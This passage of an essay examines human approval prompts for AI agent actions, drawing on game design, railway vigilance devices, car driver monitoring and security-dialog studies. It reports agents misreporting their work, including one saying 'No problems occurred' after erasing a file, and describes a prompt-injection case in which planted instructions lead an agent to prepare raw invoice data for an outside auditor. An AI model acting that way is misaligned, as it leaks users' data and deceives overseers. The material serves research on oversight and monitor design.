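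YoloFS covers only files on the user's machine, so it couldn't hold back the deletion of a branch on a remote server. For actions like that, the prompt could at least show whether a mistake would be permanent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. An operator could then distinguish a branch that someone can restore from the only copy of a colleague's work.

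### A harmless step in a forbidden sequence

Even a full description of an action's immediate effect may not be enough, because the reason to refuse it may lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then requests approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

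An operator who checks this request finds nothing wrong. The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey who check the file name or the command would have no reason to object. The action is wrong only because of where the file's contents came from and what the user said at the start, and the request shows neither.

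Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. Sending a file to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, which is visible in the request itself. To detect cumulative violations, they built a monitor that records what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's own description, and tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies this rule:

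L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the ancestry of z, which is all the material z may derive from. Under the rule, the new file's ancestry includes at least the ancestry of everything that went into it. The raw invoice rows therefore remain in the ancestry of report.csv, whatever the agent names the file.

The rule deliberately includes too much, since an input may have left no trace in the output. A legitimate file of totals would also have the raw rows in its ancestry, because the agent must read the rows to add them up. A person or a further check therefore has to look at the step in between to see whether the agent copied the rows or summed them.

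### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each participant decided 12 cases, six violations and six legitimate, for a total of 960 decisions. The cases involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score |
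|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact action | The description and the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Chronological log | The exact action, the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

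In the invoice case, a conventional prompt would show little more than a request to send a report to the auditor. The exact-action screen would add the tool, the file and the recipient, all of which look fine. The log would add the words "summary totals only" and a list of events, including the agent selecting raw rows.

The consequence screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the same facts. Directly above the buttons, it also shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor.

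The unsafe approval rate, the share of actions people should have refused but approved, fell from 55.0% (66 of 120) with the conventional prompt to 24.2% (29 of 120) with the consequence screen. The legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable actions approved, fell from 91.7% (110 of 120) to 85.8% (103 of 120). Most of the additional refusals were of unsafe actions, so overall accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.8%. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated their workload at 27 for the conventional prompt and at 43 to 44 for the log and the consequence screen.

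Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. Participants approved 39 unsafe actions with the log and 29 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for differences between people and cases, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence screen may well help, but the data are also compatible with no effect. They estimated that it lowered legitimate approvals by 1.7 points, with a range from a 10.9-point drop to a 7.5-point rise.

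The consequence screen was no better than the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved seven out of 30 such violations with either screen. A single statement may leave out too many of the steps.

Half of the cases were violations, which is far more than most operators would see. Suppose only ten in 1,000 actions are bad and people respond at the same rates as in the study. Replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence screen would stop about three more bad actions, but would also lead people to wrongly refuse about 58 more good ones. That might be worthwhile to prevent the leak of a company's invoices, but not to prevent mistakes that take ten minutes to repair. The rates would probably change too, because people who rarely see a violation may stop looking for one.

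### Four principles for an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence screen on four principles, which would also suit the agent that wants to delete remote branches:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The prompt shows the original instructions word for word, so the operator doesn't have to judge the action from memory. Above the delete command, the operator would see "clean up old branches".
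2. **Bind the approval to the exact action.** The details come from the monitor's record, not from the agent's paraphrase, and the software checks again if they change after the review. The operator would see the name of every branch that the command would delete.
3. **Compose the consequence.** One statement combines the proposed action with the earlier events that matter. It might tell the operator that the command would remove six branches from the shared server, including two with work that exists nowhere else.
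4. **Keep every claim checkable.** Each statement links to the events that support it, and gaps in the evidence appear as gaps. If the agent never found out who owns a branch, the prompt would list the owner as unknown.

The experiment did not test each principle separately. Participants with the exact-action screen had the details of the action, and those with the log also had the user's instructions and the history. Only the comparison between the log and the consequence screen tested the composed statement and its links, and its result was uncertain. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving operators the request, the exact action and the history than for any particular way of arranging them.

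The consequence screen describes what would happen and deliberately leaves the reviewer to check that against "summary totals only". A red label reading "violation" would have given one group of participants the answer and spoiled the comparison. It would also have made the prompt more like a QTE icon, which a player can obey without looking at the scene.

### When the summary is wrong

A composed statement saves the reviewer from reconstructing the history, but the reviewer then has to trust the statement. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident, incorrect summary could produce the automation bias their design is meant to counter.

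The researchers assumed that the statements in their user study were correct, and tested the monitor separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a complete record of the agent's actions, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. When the monitor failed to catch a violation, a reviewer who relied on the summary might do worse than one who had to read the log.

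An experiment with a different review screen shows how this could happen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The participants saw the usual record of the agent's steps, and for some questions they also saw a list of the task's requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers based these marks on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met received a tick.

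The new screen helped people find errors faster, but it barely changed their accuracy, which was 77.1%, compared with 72.9% with the usual record. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the usual record. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of that increase is very uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed to it.

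In an earlier round of the same research, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes an agent that reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In 68% of the cases where they could determine how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

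In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the consequence screen than with the log. The tasks differed, and so did the source of the summaries. Hossain and colleagues assumed that the summaries were correct and based on recorded events, while the ticks repeated the agent's own mistakes. An independent record and links to the evidence may therefore matter most when a summary is wrong, but the approval rates in their study don't measure that situation.

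The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests of two agents under attack, automatic blocking reduced the share of runs with an unauthorised effect from 43% to 5% for one agent and from 48% to 6% for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving the clear cases to the software and sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of the missing evidence. They also propose an experiment that would measure how often reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

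## What a required response proves

Even when a prompt displays all the right evidence, the operator can answer it without reading any. How much to rely on an approval depends partly on how likely the operator would have been to approve the same action if it had been unsafe.

### An approval as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest to use with odds. If nine in ten of an agent's actions are safe, the odds that any one of them is safe are 9 to 1. An approval changes the odds like this:

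odds after approval = odds before approval × P(approve | safe) / P(approve | unsafe)

If an operator is as likely to approve an unsafe action as a safe one, the ratio P(approve | safe) / P(approve | unsafe) is 1, and an approval doesn't change the odds that the action is safe.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 branch deletions, of which 900 are fine and 100 are mistakes. An operator who isn't reading approves 90% of both kinds, so 810 good deletions and 90 bad ones go ahead. One approved deletion in ten is a mistake, the same share as before the review. Another operator also approves 90% of the good deletions but only 30% of the bad ones, so 810 good deletions and 30 bad ones go ahead, and one in 28 is a mistake.

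The operator who wasn't reading refused 100 deletions, which might look careful in a log, but 90 of those deletions were safe. The overall approval rate doesn't reveal the ratio either. Anthropic's 93% approval rate could come from careless users or from careful users whose agent rarely goes wrong. Calculating the ratio requires knowing which actions were unsafe, which is one reason to use planted test cases.

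Some of the experiments described earlier allow an estimate of this ratio. In Hossain and colleagues' study, it was about 1.7 with the conventional prompt and 3.6 with the consequence screen. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later. Even if they had approved every safe command, their ratio would have been only 1.2 at first and 1.05 later.

### What a button press does establish

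The same formula gives a very different result when the question is whether anyone is there. The button is almost never pressed when nobody is present and usually pressed when somebody is, so the ratio is enormous. A single press can therefore be excellent evidence that someone is at the controls while providing no evidence about the action on the screen. A required response that shows only that someone is there and awake is a presence check.

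QTEs require little more than this, by design. In *Why are QTE’s so popular?*, the game designer Raph Koster (2013) compares the QTE to whack-a-mole. He explains that story-heavy games need an activity that doesn't break the flow, and that the QTE suits them because it "requires next to zero conscious thought". Developers of big-budget games also want to exclude as few players as possible, and almost anyone can understand a single button. Koster finds this ironic, because fast reactions are not a skill that a mass audience has or especially enjoys using.

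An approval gate with the same kind of button is just as easy to answer without thinking.

### Train drivers who answer without waking

Railways have used presence checks for decades. Many locomotives have a vigilance device, a timer that starts when the driver stops touching the controls. After a set time a light flashes, then an alarm sounds, and if the driver still does nothing, the train brakes automatically. Pressing a button resets the timer.

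In March 2024 two iron ore trains were queuing to unload near Port Hedland in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau used locomotive data to reconstruct what happened next in *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024). The train in front moved up, and the driver behind opened the throttle to follow. Over the next six minutes this driver acknowledged four audible alarms but never slowed down. The trains were 47 metres apart when the driver acknowledged the last alarm. Fourteen seconds later the rear train hit the one ahead at 12 km/h.

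The driver had over 30 years' experience and felt well rested before the shift, but had been sleeping badly, with the light on, for fear of spider bites. The driver remembered opening the throttle and then nothing until the impact, and thought it must have been a microsleep, a lapse into sleep lasting a few seconds. Each press had reset the 90-second timer, so the emergency brake never came on.

Nobody was hurt at Port Hedland, but a similar accident in the same state killed a driver at Jumperkine in December 2019. According to the ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024), a freight train had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours before it came to a yellow signal and then a red one. It passed the red signal at about 72 km/h and hit a stationary grain train. For about six minutes before the red signal, the driver's only recorded action was pressing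 the vigilance button.

The ATSB lists five earlier accidents of this kind, from 1990 to 2010, in the United States, Britain and Australia. American investigators of a 2004 collision in Texas reasoned that pressing the button is so well practised that it is nearly a reflex, whereas working out what a signal means takes a higher level of thought. A person who is falling asleep can therefore still press the button after losing the ability to interpret signals.

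Accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out drivers whom the alarm woke in time. Vigilance devices stop a train whose driver has collapsed, and some drivers say the alarm can wake them up. The accidents show that a person can press without being properly awake, but not how often people press without paying attention.

In the recordings from both trains, the timing of the responses was a clue that the devices did not use. Early in the journey to Jumperkine, the driver usually responded to the light, but in the last 35 minutes most responses came only after the alarm had sounded. At Port Hedland, all four of the final presses came 78 to 80 seconds into the cycle, several seconds after the alarm had started. The devices accepted slow and quick presses alike. Approval software could also record how long an operator takes to respond, although at a gate the worrying sign might be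 an answer that comes too quickly for anyone to have read the prompt.

### Making the check less predictable

After a collision in New South Wales in 1997, Haworth, Regan and Larsson reviewed a vigilance system that required a press at least every 60 seconds. The crew had passed signals at danger and kept acknowledging the system until the collision was inevitable.

The Monash University review of these devices, which the ATSB summarises, found that drivers had learned to press before the light came on, so they no longer needed to look at it. Some drivers described pressing an imaginary button in the car on the way home, or on a sleeping partner. The researchers blamed the fixed interval, which let drivers succeed by pressing early.

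A commenter on Koster's essay says that someone who knows the pattern can play a rhythm game by keeping time internally, whereas a QTE requires the player to see the alert. This fits the finding above, since a vigilance device with a fixed cycle starts out like a QTE but becomes more like a rhythm game as the driver gains experience.

After the Port Hedland collision, the mining company BHP proposed making the intervals random and requiring drivers to use different controls for consecutive responses. There is little evidence for either change. A regulator in New South Wales argued in 2006 that random timing might not help, because drivers respond automatically to the alarm itself and not just to its rhythm. The ATSB knew of no experiment comparing fixed and random intervals. Even if random timing works, it can only make the device better at detecting whether the driver is awake, and the driver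 can still press the button without knowing what colour the last signal was.

### Nudging the steering wheel

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road, so the car has to monitor the driver. In 2021 and 2022, Tesla's Autopilot did this with a sensor that detected small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the screen showed an icon and a flashing blue light. Then alarms sounded, and finally the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

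In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent a Tesla for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. Over about 12,000 miles of driving with Autopilot on, cameras recorded the drivers' hands and eyes, and the system issued 3,858 reminders.

The drivers became better at answering reminders, but they also learned how long they could ignore the road before they needed to respond. The number of reminders per 1,000 miles that escalated past the first stage fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth. Yet first-stage reminders became 26% more frequent, and drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. Around these first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points.

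A car maker that measured only how quickly drivers responded would have concluded that they were becoming more attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. David Harkey, the IIHS's president, said in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if people learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly what the system trains them to do.

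The sensor was also a poor test of whether the driver was holding the wheel. About half of the first-stage reminders appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, presumably because the hand wasn't turning it enough. In 126 cases the driver met the sensor's requirement with another part of the body, such as a knee.

The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of its 16 lockouts. It had no comparison group without reminders, so some of the drift may have come from growing trust in the automation. But the reminders did not prevent the drift.

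A camera that follows the driver's eyes comes closer to checking attention, but it can't detect what the driver is thinking and can miss a lot. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which uses such a camera. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either crash. CNN (2026) reported that the board found the monitoring had missed glances away from the road. The safety issues also included alcohol, so the camera wasn't the only problem. The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction.

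In September 2026 an American congressman called for action on Tesla's systems, citing a news investigation that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reports that 17 of the videos were from that year. The videos can't show how common this is or how the drivers got past the checks.

### The Miicr0s0ft experiments

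Every vigilance alarm has the same correct response, so a driver can give it without taking in any information. A response tied to content requires the person to read the information that the decision depends on. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) compared several such responses with simple delays and with an ordinary dialog box.

The researchers paid people on an online work platform to review three games on other companies' websites, but secretly ran the third site themselves. It told visitors they needed a newer version of Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plugin, and then displayed what looked like a Windows installation dialog. Roughly half of the designs' participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" named as the publisher. The others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of both "o"s. No participant knew the study was about security,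 and each saw only one dialog.

The publisher's name was the only clue that the software might be dangerous. The researchers tested 12 versions of the dialog, most of them designed to draw attention to that name. Some added an obstacle when the user moved the mouse to the "install" option. Cancelling was always easy, so only the riskier choice took extra effort.

In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog. The table gives results for eight versions. Its ratio, the one from Bayes' rule, is the share who installed the genuine software divided by the share who installed the fake.

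| Version | What it did | Installed genuine software | Installed fake software | Ratio | Installed the fake and could not identify its publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing extra | 63% | 61% | 1.0 | 51% |
| Request | A second box asked the user to look at the publisher and click OK | 68% | 55% | 1.2 | 46% |
| Swipe | The user moved the mouse across the name | 56% | 36% | 1.5 | 26% |
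| Colour | The name appeared in yellow on black, with no obstacle | 65% | 39% | 1.6 | 32% |
| Retype | The user typed the name, with pasting disabled | 60% | 32% | 1.8 | 8% |
| Gradual reveal | The name vanished and reappeared letter by letter over four seconds | 56% | 30% | 1.9 | 24% |
| Highlight and delay | A moving highlight led to the name, and the user waited five seconds | 60% | 31% | 1.9 | 15% |
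| Highlight and swipe | The same highlight, and then a swipe | 67% | 32% | 2.1 | 21% |

With the plain dialog, a click on "install" was almost no evidence that the publisher was genuine. When users had to retype the publisher's name, they were 1.8 times as likely to install genuine software as fake software. If the software had been equally likely to be genuine or fake beforehand, an installed program would have had a 51% chance of being genuine with the plain dialog and a 65% chance with retyping.

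The request barely helped, although it specified exactly where to look. It is much like an "Are you sure?" box, which requires a second click that people can make as automatically as the first.

### Reading, or just slowing down

Retyping the name is the clearest example of a response tied to content, yet it didn't reduce fake installations more than a highlight and a five-second wait did. The differences among the better versions are small enough to be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from interrupting a reflex, whether or not the user has to do anything with the name.

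Retyping stood out in what people knew. Of the 31 people who typed the false name and installed the software, 23 could later pick "Miicr0s0ft" from a list, so they had read the name and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them. The other eight couldn't identify the name they had just typed, so even retyping doesn't guarantee that someone will notice what is odd about the name.

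The 23 people needed a better understanding of the risk. Another version added a line to the plain dialog, explaining that the software was too new for antivirus programs to recognise. With that line, 43% installed the fake, compared with 61% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 573 people reached a request for permissions instead of an installation. The game asked for access either to a website cookie, which is harmless, or to every file and folder on the computer. With the plain dialog, 57% granted the harmless request and 51% the dangerous one. Among those who had to retype the permission, 23% granted the harmless request and 7% the dangerous one. Only two people in the retyping group granted the dangerous request, so the ratio of 3.3 between those last two rates is very uncertain. The drop from 57% to 23% for the harmless request suggests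 that retyping put off many people who would otherwise have agreed.

The experiment also found that increasing the wait from five seconds to ten cut approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, and approvals of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. The ratio of harmless to dangerous approvals stayed close to 1.3, so the longer wait seems to have made people give up more often without helping them tell the two requests apart. Counting only the dangerous approvals would have made this look like an improvement.

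### After the same dialog many times

In the first two experiments, people saw each design once, when it was new. For the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. Each dialog had a status line with a useless count of the dialogs so far, and "yes" was the only answer available. After two and a half minutes in most versions, the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early with full pay.

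Only 14% of people with the plain dialog noticed the first time, and about three in five never noticed. With colour, which had worked well when it was new, only 15% noticed the first time. The versions with obstacles worked much better: 43% noticed with the highlight and swipe, between 56% and 59% with the reveal, the delay and the plain swipe, and 73% with retyping.

Some of that advantage came from the slower pace. In the first half, people with the plain dialog typically answered 54 dialogs, those with a delay or a swipe answered 15 to 18, and those who had to retype answered only six. To account for this, the researchers ran a shorter version in which people saw the plain dialog 22 times before the change. Just 13% noticed, so the number of dialogs can't explain the whole difference, though it may explain part of retyping's lead over the other obstacles. Annoyance may also have contributed,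 because people tired of the obstacles had more reason to try "no" as soon as they could.

The obstacles still slowed responses after practice. By the end of the first half, the median response took about 1 second with the plain dialog, 5 seconds with the swipe, 7 with the delay and 16 with retyping. Over 100 prompts, retyping would take 26 minutes instead of two.

The earlier calculation of when a prompt is worthwhile can also show where to require retyping, which adds about a quarter of a minute. For a deletion with a 1% chance of being a mistake that would take 1,000 minutes to repair, retyping makes up for the added time if it raises the operator's catch rate by 2.5 percentage points. For a routine action with a 0.1% chance of the same loss, the catch rate would have to rise by 25 points. Both figures are based on the assumption that retyping doesn't cause more wrong refusals, which the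 second experiment gives reason to doubt. Retyping belongs on a few dangerous actions, and the delay or the swipe would be easier to justify elsewhere.

### Typing the name before deleting

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, makes users type the full name of a repository, or project, before deleting it. This guards against slips, such as clicking the delete button on the wrong page. Someone who means to delete a test project will probably stop if they have to type the name of the company's main product.

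Typing a name to confirm an action is a weaker safeguard against mistaken beliefs. In 2022 Jakub Roztočil, the creator of the programming tool HTTPie, accidentally made its main repository private, which permanently removed the 54,000 "stars" that users had given it. He had meant to hide an almost empty profile page and believed it was called "httpie/httpie", which was the name of the main project. Typing that name couldn't reveal the error, because it was the name he expected. He later complained that the warning looked the same for an empty repository as for one with a ten-year history.

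Typed confirmation is also a weaker check at an approval gate than when people delete something themselves. Someone who decides to delete a repository already has one in mind, so typing the name on the screen lets them check it against the one they intended. An operator reviewing an agent's proposal may have no particular branch in mind, so copying "payments-old" from the prompt doesn't check whether the agent chose the right one.

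A better response would use information that the agent did not supply. The gate could require the operator to enter whether the user wanted to delete branches on the shared server, the local machine or both, and then compare the answer with the command. The answer "local" would block the deletion of remote branches even if the operator had not spotted the word "remote". This would take more effort than pressing a button, and an operator who didn't know what the user wanted would have to ask.

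### Pointing and calling

In a practice called pointing and calling, Japanese railway workers give a physical response tied to what they are checking. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. Workers do the same with speedometers, doors and timetables. In a 1994 test by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions without the practice and 0.38 when they both pointed and called.

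Calling out signals is a much better check than a vigilance button because the correct response changes with the signal. The response is most informative when the operator can't predict it. A driver who calls "stop" at a red signal has shown that they registered it. A call of "green" is weaker evidence because a driver who has passed 33 green signals in a row, like the one at Jumperkine, might say it out of habit.

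Pointing and calling mainly ensures that people look at something and name it. That is nearly enough for a train driver, because the rules already determine what to do at a red signal. But an operator could correctly read aloud a command to delete branches and still not know whether anyone needed them. The practice adds only a second or two and some embarrassment, but it would help most at approval gates where the likely error is misreading the action, such as a payment with one zero too many.

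### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, is meant to make people exercise some judgement by interrupting quick, intuitive decisions so that they reason more carefully. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such measures on 199 people who used a simulated AI system to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One made people wait for the AI's recommendation, another showed it only if they asked, and the third had them make their own choice first and then let them revise it.

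People followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when they saw the recommendation and an explanation straight away. The designs didn't eliminate overreliance, though, and people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. The designs were also less effective for people who don't generally enjoy effortful thinking, who may have had a greater need for them.

Making a choice first is the closest of the three to an independent judgement, because the person can't copy the AI. In the branch example, before seeing the agent's list, the operator would mark the branches to delete, and the software would then display any differences. But the operator would be doing much of the work the agent was supposed to save. That could be reasonable for six branches on a shared server, but hardly for every command in a long session.

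## Time limits, silence and refusal

Checks that make an operator think also take time, and a quick time event allows very little. Its icon shows the player which button to press, so most of the difficulty comes from the short limit. At an approval gate, the hard part is working out the answer, and a short limit leaves the operator too little time to do that.

### Response times in games

Researchers have rarely measured how fast people respond to prompts in games. *Designing for Response Tasks* (Kamawar-MacLeod and Teather, 2025) reports a closely related experiment at Carleton University, in which 25 people completed 36,000 trials of a task that many games use for fishing, cooking or fighting. A marker moves along a meter, and the player has to press a button while the marker is inside a target zone.

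The marker took one, two or four seconds to complete a cycle, and the zone covered a quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth of the meter. Players therefore had between a sixteenth of a second and one second to press before the marker left the zone. They succeeded in 79% of trials, and their successful responses took 1.2 seconds on average. Faster markers produced quicker responses but more misses. The choice of keyboard, mouse, touchpad or game controller made no significant difference.

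This task differs from pressing a button when its icon appears, because the clock started when the meter came up and the 1.2 seconds include waiting for the marker to reach the zone. A player might respond faster to a plain icon, with no marker to wait for, or slower if the icon comes as a surprise. The participants were students who knew a prompt was coming. The researchers also left out timed sequences of buttons, which many QTEs use. The experiment therefore gives only a rough scale of a second or two for game prompts.

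### How long approval decisions take

Approval decisions take much longer. In the comparison of four approval screens, Hossain and colleagues also recorded how long people took to decide.

| Screen | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% |
| Exact action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% |
| Chronological log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% |
| Consequence screen | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% |

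Even the shortest of these times is nearly 14 times as long as the average response in the Carleton experiment. People ordinarily read about four words a second, or about five words in 1.2 seconds. In that time, an operator could read "clean up old branches" but not the command, the branch names or anything the agent had done before.

A more generous limit could still do damage. A 16-second limit would cut off about half of the decisions made with the conventional prompt and more than half of those made with each of the other screens. The share cut off would be largest for the screens that give people the most to read, and people approved fewer unsafe actions with those screens.

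Longer decisions weren't always better. People took about five seconds longer with the log than with the consequence screen, yet they approved more unsafe actions, perhaps because they spent some of that time piecing the events together. Making people wait can also fail to help. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues doubled a forced delay, people granted fewer requests, both harmless and dangerous. Operators need enough time to read the screen, but that time helps only if the screen gives them useful information.

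### Drivers who have to take back control

Hossain and colleagues didn't test time limits, but researchers studying automated cars have. Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and alert the driver when they reach a situation they can't handle. The driver then has a limited time to take over, called the time budget. This kind of takeover is closer to an approval gate than a QTE is, because the driver has to understand the scene before choosing what to do.

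*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on the subject. It distinguishes between when drivers are physically ready, for example with their hands back on the wheel, and when they start to control the car consciously. Drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, possibly because this is mostly a reflex. The time they take to start controlling the car consciously varies far more. Averages from different studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers need much longer than the average.

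The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a similar spread in simulations by Neville Stanton and Alexander Eriksson. When nothing urgent was happening, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The researchers advised car designers to plan for the whole range instead of the average.

People can click "approve" before they understand the situation, just as drivers can put a hand back on the wheel before they do. A time limit based on how quickly operators click would probably be too short for operators who read the request first.

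Drivers with a shorter time budget generally take over sooner but drive less well afterward. A very long budget can also cause problems, because a driver who sees no danger yet may mistake the alert for a false alarm. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, but in one study older people preferred 45 seconds over 15.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested a fixed budget of seven seconds for drivers to take control. Seven seconds is a common choice in research, while Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten. In a simulator at 100 km/h, each of the 57 participants took over nine times, in traffic of varying density and after memory tasks of varying difficulty.

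In heavier traffic, people braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but it didn't significantly change whether they felt they had enough time. An operator interrupted by a prompt during other work might likewise need longer without realising it.

Every driver in the experiment had seven seconds in total, and those who took control within one or two seconds, leaving five or six, did best. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin of about five or six seconds. But the faster drivers may have done better because they were more alert, not because they had more time left.

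A paused agent often has no external deadline like the one an obstacle on the road sets for a car. In that case, the developer chooses any time limit.

### Limits that people can extend

Some people can't meet a short deadline however alert they are. The Game Accessibility Guidelines quote a player with multiple sclerosis who can manage single button presses but relies on his wife for a game that demands rapid ones. The guidelines advise developers who can't avoid QTEs to let players simplify or skip them.

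Xbox's accessibility guidance has separate advice for time limits that aren't part of a game's main challenge, such as a message that will sign the player out in 20 seconds, as opposed to a strict lap timer in a racing game. Players have to notice the message, read it, decide and physically respond. Some players, including people with low vision or limited dexterity, may need much more time to do this.

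Developers should avoid such limits where they can. Otherwise, players should be able to turn the limit off beforehand or make it at least ten times as long. They should also get a warning and at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action, and they should be able to extend it at least ten times. Limits of more than 20 hours are exempt.

An approval gate is more like the sign-out message than the lap timer, because it isn't meant to test the operator's speed. By this standard, an operator could extend a five-minute limit to 50 minutes. Pressing a button for more time is only a presence check, but that is enough to show that someone is there and hasn't finished deciding.

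### What failure costs in a game

Rogers describes several penalties for a player who runs out of time. In the knife fight in Resident Evil 4, a missed prompt kills the hero, and the player may have to repeat the whole scene, including the dialogue. The penalty is milder in one Shenmue chase, where a fleeing man knocks over a box of fruit. If the player misses the prompt to dodge it, the hero trips and the chase lasts longer. In God of War, a player who misses a prompt while attacking a hydra falls back to the deck of a ship. The hydra recovers, and the player has to weaken it again before trying again.

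Shenmue II is much harsher. The hero has to cross narrow planks on each floor of a ruined building, and every few steps he leans to one side and the player must press left or right. If the player misses once, the hero falls to his death and the player has to repeat the journey from the last saved position. A perfect run takes about ten minutes, but Rogers estimates that a player who keeps failing might need a dozen hours. The hero's companion is already waiting at the top because he took the elevator, an option the player never had.

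All of these penalties take up the player's time and may frustrate them, but they harm nobody else, and the player gets another attempt. A player who dies in the knife fight has seen which attack is coming and can be ready for it next time. On the planks, where Rogers describes the timing as random, practice would train the player's reactions more than their memory.

Some of an agent's mistakes do as little harm as a missed button press in a game. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where 0 is a reversible change within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. An operator can learn from mistakes near the bottom of this scale much as a player does. Mistakes near the top may allow no second attempt, and they can harm people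 who never saw the approval prompt.

The operator may not learn that an approval was wrong. A game shows the death scene immediately, but the owner of a deleted branch might be on holiday and not discover the loss for two weeks. By then the operator may have approved many similar deletions, all of which seemed to go well.

### When nobody answers

In most QTEs, pressing nothing has the same result as pressing the wrong button. An approval gate has to treat silence separately from refusal, because an operator who doesn't respond may be at lunch, asleep or still reading. The developer can choose among four basic defaults.

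| Default | What happens | When it is defensible | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | The agent stays paused | Nothing gets worse in the meantime | The request goes out of date |
| Refuse | The request expires and the action doesn't run | Someone can easily make the request again | Necessary work doesn't get done |
| Escalate | The request goes to another person | That person is available and knows enough to decide | The new reviewer understands the action less well |
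| Proceed | The action runs without an answer | The action is easy to reverse and delay would do more harm | Nobody has checked the action |

A gate can combine several of these. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense claim waits up to seven days for a person's approval. The software sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the claim to a manager after 24. If nobody answers within seven days, the task ends in an error and the claim isn't processed. The sample code only prints the reminder and the escalation message, so a developer has to add the code that contacts someone.

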